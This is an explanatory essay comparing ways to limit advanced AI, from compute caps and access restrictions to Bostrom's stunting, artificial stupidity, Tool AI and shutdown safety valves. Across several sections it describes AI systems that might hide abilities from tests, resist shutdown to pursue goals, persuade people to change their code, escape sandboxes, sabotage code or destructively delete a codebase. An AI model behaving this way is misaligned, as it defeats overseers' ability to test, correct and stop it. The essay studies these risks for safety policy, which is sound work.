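# Deliberately reducing AI capability for safety, compared with other ways of limiting advanced AI

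## Ways to limit what an AI system can do

A capability limit is any deliberate measure that keeps an AI system less able, or less available, than its developer could make it. Governments could cap the computing power used in training. Companies could develop new systems more slowly, train them to lack particular dangerous skills, or release a finished system only to a few trusted users. All these proposals are based on the observation that the skills that make an AI system useful also make it dangerous. A system that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises biology papers can help someone plan an attack. If danger grows with ability, limiting ability should reduce the danger.

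Limiting an AI system may not reduce the overall danger. A less careful rival may build what one company declined to build, and a system that is never released to the public may still run inside the company that made it. Risk displacement here means a fall in risk in one place that is wholly or partly offset by a rise elsewhere or later. Its likelihood depends on what a limit restricts and what it leaves unrestricted, which in turn depends on how developers build AI systems.

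### How developers make a model

The AI systems discussed here are general-purpose, so a single one can write text, program, analyse data and operate a computer. Each is built around a model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. The connections between these units vary in strength, and the numbers that record those strengths are called weights. An algorithm sets the weights during training by measuring the network's mistake on each example and adjusting the weights slightly to make the mistake smaller. After enough examples, the weights contain the model's knowledge and abilities. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, because they are only a large set of numbers.

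*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, divides AI development into six stages. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train a network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they prepare the base model for use by showing it examples of good answers or by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage. The total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Building a leading system from scratch now costs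 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The fourth stage turns the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers may also add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and act online as an AI agent. The developer then deploys the system, making it available either to outside customers or only to its own staff. Afterwards, the developer monitors how people use the system and issues updates.

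A model can gain abilities after pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. With more computation at inference, a model can work through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers can also transfer abilities between models through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

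### Inputs, model and access

A limit can act on the inputs to training, on the model itself, or on access to the model. This division fairly closely follows *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which lists four inputs: compute, algorithmic insights, data and talent. The simplest limit on an input is a compute cap, which bans training runs above a stated amount of compute. A threshold that only triggers duties, such as reporting, is milder. Governments have also restricted chips, as when the United States introduced export controls on AI chips bound for China in October 2022.

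The main advantage of limiting inputs, such as training compute, is that the limits take effect before a dangerous ability exists. However, they reduce useful abilities along with dangerous ones, because a model trained with less compute tends to be worse at nearly everything, including both medicine and malware. They also work only while the input is scarce, so a rule about large chip clusters does not affect a model that someone can train on ordinary hardware.

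Limits on the model are more selective. Capability removal means making a model lack an ability, either by leaving it out of training or by training it away. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, and the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0, a rival image generator, did something similar. Anderljung and Hazell class data filtering as an intervention on the model, even though it technically acts on an input. Their classification seems right, because filtering aims to limit what one particular model can do.

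Limits on access control who may use a model and for what, without changing the model's abilities. A developer can check customers against lists of known criminals, filter requests and answers, or use staged release, which gives a model to a few users first and to more later. Filters can block harmless requests, as in early 2023, when DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

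Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of how much access a developer can give outsiders to a model. At one end, outsiders cannot interact with it at all. Further along, they can use it through an app, then send it requests from their own software, then fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) on the developer's servers. Near the far end is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. Unlike the other steps, releasing the weights cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or force them to accept a correction. Users can also easily remove protections in the surrounding software. Early users of Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

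### Inability and control

A model that never learned to design a toxin and one that knows how but refuses to say may look identical to a customer who asks, but relying on the first is very different from relying on the second. Engineers can express this difference in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways must approve a safety case before they license a facility.

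*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the arguments used in safety cases into types, including intrinsic and control arguments. An intrinsic argument is that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". A control argument is that the system has a dangerous ability but restrictions keep anyone from using it. This second argument holds only if the restrictions work, nobody modifies the system to escape them, and nobody steals the weights.

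An intrinsic argument is hard to prove because it claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Fine-tuning or better scaffolding can also give a model the skill after the test.

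A control argument does not have to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it does have to show that the controls would withstand attempts to evade them. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier guide to the same kind of reasoning, recommends that testers look for ways users or the AI system itself might evade the controls, and then assume that some of them will pursue their best strategy. The guide also points out that if the weights are not secure, irresponsible people could run the system with the controls removed. The developer of an open-weight model hands over the weights on the day of release, so it cannot rely on a control argument that requires keeping them secure and has to show that the model lacks the ability.

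Lee and colleagues classify refusal as intrinsic when it is trained into the model, and as control only when outside software enforces it. This fits poorly with their own wording, because a trained refusal does not hold "regardless of how it is modified", since users of open-weight models can undo safety training with further training. It is cleaner to classify limits by whether the model still has the ability. Refusals, filters and automatic switches to a weaker model are then all safeguards, meaning measures that block an ability without removing it.

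The line between lacking an ability and being kept from using it depends partly on how hard the ability is to restore. Unlearning, which is training that suppresses particular knowledge or skills in a finished model, aims to make the model truly unable to use them. But if a few hours of further training would bring a skill back, unlearning should be treated as a safeguard rather than a loss of ability. The practical question is how much time, money and expertise it takes to restore the ability, and who has them.

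The choice between the two arguments is likely to get harder as models become more capable. When models were weak, developers could make an intrinsic argument without extra work. Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer must either switch to a control argument or remove that ability. Capability removal can therefore be seen as an attempt to keep using the simpler intrinsic argument for longer.

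### Misuse and the system's own conduct

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents. It also leaves out harm that a system does without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues put such harm under malfunctions, a category that runs from fabricated facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. (They have a further category for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, which most capability limits do not target.)

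A limit can reduce misuse without preventing harm that the system causes on its own. Customer checks may keep a fraudster from using a model, but they do not stop an agent from damaging files while working for an honest customer. Removing knowledge of pathogens should make a model less helpful to a would-be bioterrorist, but an agent does not need virology to break out of a test environment. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, which does not ensure that it will avoid harmful steps nobody requested.

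Sandboxing confines an agent so that it cannot act directly on the outside world. This reduces the damage the agent can do by itself, but it does not stop a person from reading dangerous instructions off the screen and carrying them out.

Some abilities increase both the risk of misuse and the risk that a system escapes control. Skill at finding software flaws is useful to a criminal, and would also be useful to a system trying to get past its own restrictions. Making a model worse at this would reduce both risks, and so might a compute cap, if it held general ability down. Keeping the model from the public would mainly reduce the risk of misuse, because the developer's own staff would still be running the model and it could still try to get past its restrictions.

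### Where the risk goes

A limit on an AI system can be judged by which risk it reduces, by how much, and for how long. The size of the reduction may depend on who the user is. Taking a dangerous open-weight model off a hosting site, for example, stops casual users but not determined ones, who find a copy elsewhere. How long the reduction lasts depends largely on competing models. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that gap also holds for a dangerous skill, restricting access to a leading closed model reduces the risk only for the months until a comparable model is free to download.

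It remains to ask where the risk might have gone. There are five directions to check:

- (a) Other developers may build or release what the first one held back.
- (b) The developer's own premises may take on the risk, if staff go on using a system that outsiders cannot examine.
- (c) A later date may bring the risk back, perhaps in a worse form. During a delay unused chips and methods can accumulate, an overhang that allows faster progress when the delay ends.
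- (d) Another route may lead to the same ability. A cap on training compute does not cover extra computation at the time of use, for instance, and distillation can pass on skills that were expensive to develop.
- (e) Defenders may lose a useful tool, and so become easier to attack.

This list was made for this comparison and is not an established taxonomy, and one limit can affect risk in several of these ways at once. The last is the easiest to overlook. A system that can find a flaw for a burglar can also find it for the owner, who can then repair it. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is unfavourable when a restriction reduces legitimate use more than misuse. They still think restrictions on capability are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

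Researchers have measured displacement in a case outside AI. In 2009 the United States tightened its air-quality standard for lead. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead dropped sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, Mexican recycling plants increased production, and birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants compared with areas slightly farther away. A regulator who measured only American air would have missed the harm in Mexico. Determining whether total harm rose or fell would require adding up the effects on both sides of the border.

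Displacement does not always happen, however. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers of projects meant to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it occurs. Researchers found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where they looked for it. In 27 percent, the benefit spread to places or offences that the project had not targeted. These rates should not be applied to AI, but they are a reason not to assume that whatever one developer gives up will reappear in full somewhere else. The Center calls displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, for example by shifting crime onto more vulnerable people. The AI counterpart would be a careful company that withholds a system and so leaves the market to a careless one.

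## Arguments for making an AI system less intelligent on purpose

The idea of deliberately limiting an AI system's intelligence predates today's systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it "stunting". Much of the book is about how the makers of a superintelligence, which he defines as a mind that far outperforms people in nearly every field, could keep it under control.

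### Stunting

Bostrom divides the possible methods into motivation selection, which tries to give the system good aims, and capability control, which limits what it can do, whatever its aims are. Stunting is a form of capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises three others. Boxing minimises the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest. Tripwires are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. Stunting works on the system itself, for instance by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or withholding information.

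Bostrom thinks stunting faces a dilemma. A lightly stunted system might be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, which would remove the limit. A heavily stunted one would be safe, but it would be ordinary software. Stunting can work only if a system becomes useful at a lower level of ability than it needs to escape its limits, and its makers must keep its ability between those two levels. Bostrom doesn't say where either level lies, and both can vary. Sorting post takes less ability than designing drugs, and a system would need more ability to escape a well-built box. The dilemma is therefore mild for modest jobs but severe if the system is meant to do superhuman work.

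Bostrom warns against relying on withholding information to stunt an AI system, a method that leaves the system's reasoning intact. Suppose a superintelligent system has no sensors and receives only facts about peptide chemistry. From those facts it might work out what instruments chemists have, how they make them, and what kind of society planned the experiments. Gaps in the data would also be informative. Because this argument assumes a system that is already superintelligent, it has little bearing on whether filtering data would make a present-day model less dangerous.

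Bostrom recommends stunting only as an auxiliary measure during development. Developers could use it to slow how quickly a system gains ability and to test the system at several levels below full strength. However safe the stunted system was, another developer's system could still, perhaps only slightly later, set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

The reading group also discussed whether it would help to limit each of an AI system's abilities separately. One participant in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion proposed a list of banned subjects, including chip design, genetics and programming languages. A system never taught these subjects would not know how to break into a computer even if it reached the internet. Another participant doubted that the ban on programming could work, because understanding structure is probably integral to general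 intelligence. If so, some dangerous skills depend on the same understanding as skills that developers want to keep.

### Artificial stupidity

Bostrom left open how far to stunt a system. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed human ability as the target. They call an AI artificially stupid on a task when developers deliberately limit it to match a person's ability. Programmers were already doing this for other reasons. They made chatbots commit typing errors to pass as human, and video game enemies miss their first shot so that players could tell where it came from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to apply the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle roughly any intellectual task a person can. Their AGI would still be general but no more capable than an average person.

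Such a design needs figures for the human brain. The table lists the estimates that Trazzi and Yampolskiy collected alongside the limits they derived from them.

| Resource | Human figure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits | About 10⁷ bits, and never more than 10 Gb |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Processing an image | Up to 100 milliseconds if complex | An artificial delay that depends on size and complexity |
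| Making a choice | Time grows with the uncertainty among the options | The same rule |
| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No more than a person performs |

Under Hick's law, decision time rises linearly with the entropy of the alternatives, T = a + bH, where H is the entropy in bits and a and b are constants. For n equally likely options, H is log₂ n, so going from 2 options to 16 raises H from 1 bit to 4 bits. An AI that followed this law would slow down as its decisions became more complicated, much as people do.

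These limits are severe, and the storage limit alone would rule out the largest current models. Trazzi and Yampolskiy took 10⁷ bits from Alan Turing's 1950 estimate of what a machine would need to hold a convincing conversation. They set the upper limit at 10 Gb because a system with more could store a copy of Wikipedia, although they put the compressed text of the English Wikipedia at 12 Gb, slightly over the limit. The physicist Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that current models have up to trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, which is far over the limit whether "Gb" means gigabits or gigabytes. A small model with a few billion weights could fit if the limit is in gigabytes.

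Limits on hardware also have a weakness, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves point out. The brain's methods may not be efficient, so a machine with better methods could outperform a person while doing fewer operations. For example, one reader on the forum where the paper was posted noted that chess programs now compete on less and less hardware and can beat the best human players while running on a phone.

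The software limits are meant to close such gaps. Developers would forbid the system from rewriting its own code, or encrypt the code to make rewriting harder. The system might still persuade a person to make the changes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that a system with only human intelligence would not be persuasive enough, but this assumes that the other limits have already worked.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also recommend copying human cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgment. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things take, would keep the system from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only the usual use of an object, would keep it from hacking anything. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave the same under light and heavy supervision. They tested none of these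 conjectures. They accept that some of the biases produce irrational behaviour, and they call for caution. People have all of these biases and some have still carried out coups, so the biases may not prevent an AI takeover.

Matching a human closely would be difficult. To specify human limits completely, developers would have to know which questions a person could answer in a given time and which answers they would probably give. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that this is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for human in any conversation. Developers would therefore need the kind of AI that the limits are supposed to contain, so they have to settle for rough upper limits. In the journal version, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), Trazzi and Yampolskiy left out the list of biases and asked data scientists to build a shared collection of measurements of human limits.

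The 2018 paper ends by acknowledging major limitations of its design. The design assumes that AGI will come from neural networks that emulate the parts of the brain. Preventing self-improvement may prove very difficult. A system this heavily constrained may not be generally intelligent at all, which is one side of Bostrom's dilemma. The design also couldn't be extended to make a safe superintelligence.

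### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Reducing every ability to human level sacrifices a lot of capability, and Aguirre's essay proposes a less drastic option. He treats AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy (acting without someone directing each step), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks the main danger comes from systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. If so, developers can avoid that danger by keeping any one of the three low, however high the other two are.

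His argument for limiting generality is that narrow systems are more predictable. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only ever play chess. People cannot foresee even what kinds of things a general system will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it picked up many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

Aguirre wants governments to prevent the full combination and developers to build what he calls Tool AI instead. He thinks tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including advances in medicine, science and education, because developers can train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any well-defined task. Developers could also combine several tools into a larger system under human oversight. He expects tools to be disruptive but considers their risks governable, like those of other powerful technologies.

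One weakness in this case is that the safety of Tool AI depends partly on engineering that does not exist yet. Aguirre defines Tool AI as a combination of general-purpose AI at an average human level, narrow AI and guaranteed control. But he also writes that AI systems, as developers now make them, are unpredictable both in practice and in principle, so present methods cannot provide the guarantee his definition requires.

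The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adopts Aguirre's scheme and pairs each property with a line of research. Developers can limit autonomy by sandboxing an agent, and generality by using unlearning to remove knowledge of high-risk fields. They can limit intelligence by matching the system to the job, since many people use chatbots only to look up facts, summarise text or brainstorm. However, unlearning leaves a model almost as general as before, because a model that has lost its knowledge of pathogens can still write, program and plan.

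The Consensus illustrates the scheme with a hypothetical self-driving car. The car is highly autonomous because it steers and brakes without human input, and highly intelligent because it drives better than any human. But it is not general. To escape human control, it would need abilities such as copying its software to another computer, obtaining money or deceiving its mechanics, and skill at driving doesn't help with any of these. The Consensus therefore rates the risk of losing control of the car as negligible.

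The example applies to loss of control but not to every kind of harm. A software flaw could make thousands of cars brake at the wrong moment, and a criminal could send one into a crowd. The car also might not stay narrow. If the manufacturer connected it to a general-purpose model for passengers to chat with, and let that model issue commands to the car, the combined system would be autonomous, intelligent and general.

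The other two pairs of properties leave different risks. An intelligent and general system without autonomy is an adviser, which people can still misuse. A general and autonomous system with little intelligence is a clumsy agent, more likely to break things than to take over. Someone can add the missing property to either system later. Autonomy is probably the easiest to add, because scaffolding can supply it without changing the weights. The Singapore Consensus reports that releases of AI agents increased sharply during 2025 and that they became more autonomous, so the market has been moving away from the adviser that the scheme would allow.

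### Objections

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes artificial stupidity as a response to the fear that a superintelligence might not share human values and might betray people after a period of good behaviour. Making a system less able, for example by giving it a slower processor, would not improve its values, and if the limit failed, nothing else would restrain it.

Defenders can answer that the limit can work without improving the system's aims. If nothing the system can do gives it a real chance of escaping control, it will stay under control whatever its aims. This is a good answer to concerns about escape, and it also covers Aguirre's worry that many of the risks would remain even if the system's aims were good. But a weak system with bad aims could still do smaller harms, such as sabotaging the code it writes or misleading the people it advises.

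Trazzi and Yampolskiy also think that some biases would improve the system's aims. The bandwagon effect would lead the system to adopt the values of the group around it, and conservatism would keep its initial values from changing. But the bandwagon effect helps only if the group's values are good, and if the initial values are bad, conservatism would preserve them and make the system harder to correct.

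Weaker systems also make more mistakes. The planning fallacy might cause an AI's takeover attempt to fail, but it would also cause errors when the AI schedules work at a hospital. According to the Singapore Consensus, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A less competent agent with the same permissions might make such mistakes more often, so lowering a system's intelligence without reducing its autonomy could lead to more accidents.

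Trazzi and Yampolskiy draw a partial reply from research on how people handle two kinds of error. A false alarm and a missed danger rarely do equal harm, and people lean towards the less harmful error even when that makes them wrong more often. If a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 100, even though most of the alarms may be false. A less capable AI with this bias could make more mistakes in total but do less damage. However, it would have to know which mistakes are the most harmful, and a less intelligent system may be worse at judging that. A stronger reply is to give weak systems easy work that a person can check, which means limiting their autonomy as well.

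Any limit that depends on measuring ability may come too late. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer considers a policy of testing whether a system has become dangerously capable and switching it off if it has. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. By the time a test reveals the danger, the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports the same worry in its summary of Bostrom's book: controls must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

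Bostrom's tripwires offer a partial answer. Developers could test a system's abilities frequently and pause it before it became dangerously capable, or as soon as it began to improve faster than they expected. This works if ability grows gradually between tests and the system does not hide what it can do. It also depends on what people do after a pause, and Bostrom warns that impatient managers may simply switch the system back on.

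Conitzer explores a stranger alternative, in which the system's primary goal is to be shut down and useful work is its second choice. The developers put the system inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them, and make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system out. If they feared manipulation, for example, they could set puzzles about what other people are thinking, and a correct solution would unlock the switch. A weak system could not reach the switch, so it would do its work instead. A dangerous one would turn itself off, so the developers would not have to detect the danger in time with an outside test. Conitzer acknowledges that the developers might misjudge which abilities are dangerous, that the system might learn to manipulate people through its text channel before it could open the inner sandbox, and that training might fail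 to produce the intended goal.

Limits on inputs, such as a compute cap, largely avoid the timing problem because they do not wait for a test result.

Competition is another difficulty. A reader on the forum where Trazzi and Yampolskiy's paper appeared said its proposal would work only if everyone adopted it, but each developer had a selfish reason to make its AI slightly smarter than its competitors'. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's annual economic output, about $100 trillion, by automating human labour. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A political scientist in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion complained that writers on AI control keep saying "we", when even a single country has several security agencies that keep secrets from one another.

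A co-author replied on the forum that he saw artificial stupidity as a way to contain a system during safety testing. On this narrower view, a developer would limit a system's intelligence while examining it and could release a stronger version later. The developer would lose little besides time, so rivals would gain less. The co-author conceded that a laboratory might skip the tests but called that a separate problem. The reading guide suggests that a controlled system might also be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation. If so, the careful developer would not fall far behind, but this depends on the same gap between useful and dangerous ability whose existence Bostrom doubted.

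Aguirre would rather change the incentive to remove limits from AI systems. Besides caps on computing power, he proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that their developers would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt. A company that removed the limits would then gain a stronger product but take on a much larger legal risk. The proposal works only where courts can enforce it, and a developer in a country without such a law could gain the stronger product without the added risk. Aguirre accepts that containing AI in the longer term will need international agreements.

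### Questions that argument cannot settle

Bostrom, Trazzi and Yampolskiy, and Aguirre all support their proposals with reasoning and examples, but none of them built a limited system to test. Much of the disagreement is about quantities. Stunting is worthwhile if there is a wide gap between useful and dangerous ability and nearly worthless if there is none, but nobody can determine how wide the gap is by argument alone. Human ability is also an imprecise target, since estimates of the brain's storage differ by a factor of 100,000.

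Experiments are needed to determine whether developers can lower one ability without affecting the others, and the answer may differ between virology and programming. Assessing the objection about mistakes requires weighing frequent small accidents against a rare disaster, and there is no agreed way to do that. Rivals clearly have a motive to remove a limit, but how many would do so, and how soon, depends on how much they lose by keeping it and on who enforces it.

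## Caps on training compute and measurements of algorithmic progress

Training compute is much easier to specify than human ability. Before training starts, developers can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of data. Legislators have therefore written compute figures into law, and some of the most detailed proposals for an international limit on AI rely on them too.

### Why compute

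Compute is a stand-in for what regulators care about, a model's abilities. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting model, but they say nobody can confidently predict those in advance (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss any danger that nobody thought to test for. A compute limit doesn't depend on such tests.

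Compute also requires equipment that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own supply chain, but for now a government could track most chips from the factory to the data centre, which it could not do with ideas or data.

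The word "compute" can refer to training compute, a total measured in FLOP, or to hardware capacity, a speed measured in FLOP per second. Even a small group of chips can reach a large total if it runs for long enough, so a government that limits training compute usually has to monitor hardware as well.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, above which large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

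None of these laws caps compute. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in Brussels, San Francisco or New York if it carries out the required duties. The thresholds identify models that deserve attention, and an outdated threshold can be corrected without much harm. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can change the AI Act's figure by a delegated act, without Parliament's full approval. An outdated cap is more serious because it may permit a model it was meant to prevent.

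### A cap regime step by step

Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of a treaty to cap training compute. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto decisions of its technical body. Barnett, who helped write the treaty, restates the regime without its figures in *The Closing Window* (2026) and asks what could make it impossible to introduce later.

The draft sorts training runs by size.

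| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's extra duties, which is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods would make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time the agreement took effect. People could keep using existing models.

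A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to show the technical body its code, data and estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause training if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

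To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility open to inspectors. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The number 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster could do modest training but could not break the main ban quickly.

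Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that nobody could hide a data centre with 100,000 H100s and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. To keep new chips from disappearing, inspectors would track them from fabrication to installation, and owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any.

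Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. They could also use slow cables between chips to prevent training while still allowing models to run, because with the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

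The regime concentrates on training because models are much harder to control once trained. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Aguirre would cap the compute used to run models as well as to train them, so that a system could neither become too powerful nor run too fast. He would build part of the enforcement into the chips. Scher and colleagues would inspect the chips that run existing models but would not cap how much those models run.

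Finally, the draft would restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. These restrictions are the most controversial part of the proposal, and they are included because training methods improve so quickly.

### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers express this algorithmic progress as a yearly rate. A rate of 3 means the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

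Scher and colleagues take their rate of 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses mainly on pre-training, so it largely leaves out the recent gains from post-training. Bengio and colleagues, also citing research from 2024, give a range of 2 to 6.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a central estimate of 6. Most are from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the others are from Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Since a single test soon becomes too easy to separate new models, they began by placing 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Their formula for a model's score on a test is

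score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply the score rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Models trained with the same methods have the same b, so comparing large and small ones gives k. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

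This estimate is based on little data. Each Llama family contains only four models, and results differ so much between families that the plausible rates run from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, and got a central rate of 9. Both calculations assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale of training.

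The equation can also be used to estimate how much a cap might slow progress. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were held constant, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year. On these central estimates, freezing training compute would slow progress by a little under half. A cap below the compute used to train today's largest models would also force developers to start from a lower level of capability.

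The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), where "catch-up" means reaching a level that another model has already reached. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date and finds a rate between 16× and 60× per year.

There are several reasons to think the sixtyfold estimate is too high. Developers may tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions may leak into the training data. Newer models may also use more compute when they run, which saves training compute without saving compute overall. Distillation also inflates the estimate, because a student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation. Some of these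 objections matter less to a regulator than to a scientist. If distillation lets someone build a dangerous model below the cap, the cap has failed, even if methods have improved less than sixtyfold.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If algorithmic progress divides the required compute by r each year, the requirement will be 10²⁶ / rᵗ FLOP after t years and will fall tenfold every 12 / log₁₀ r months.

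| Yearly rate | Source | Tenfold fall | Fall to 10²⁴ FLOP | Fall to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 25 months | 50 months | 8.4 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 31 months | 5.1 years |
| 60 | MIRI, upper estimate | 7 months | 13 months | 2.2 years |

Once algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train the dangerous model to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train it legally with the inspectors' approval. At 10²² FLOP, nobody would need approval, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore delays the ability to train the model legally by about one to four years.

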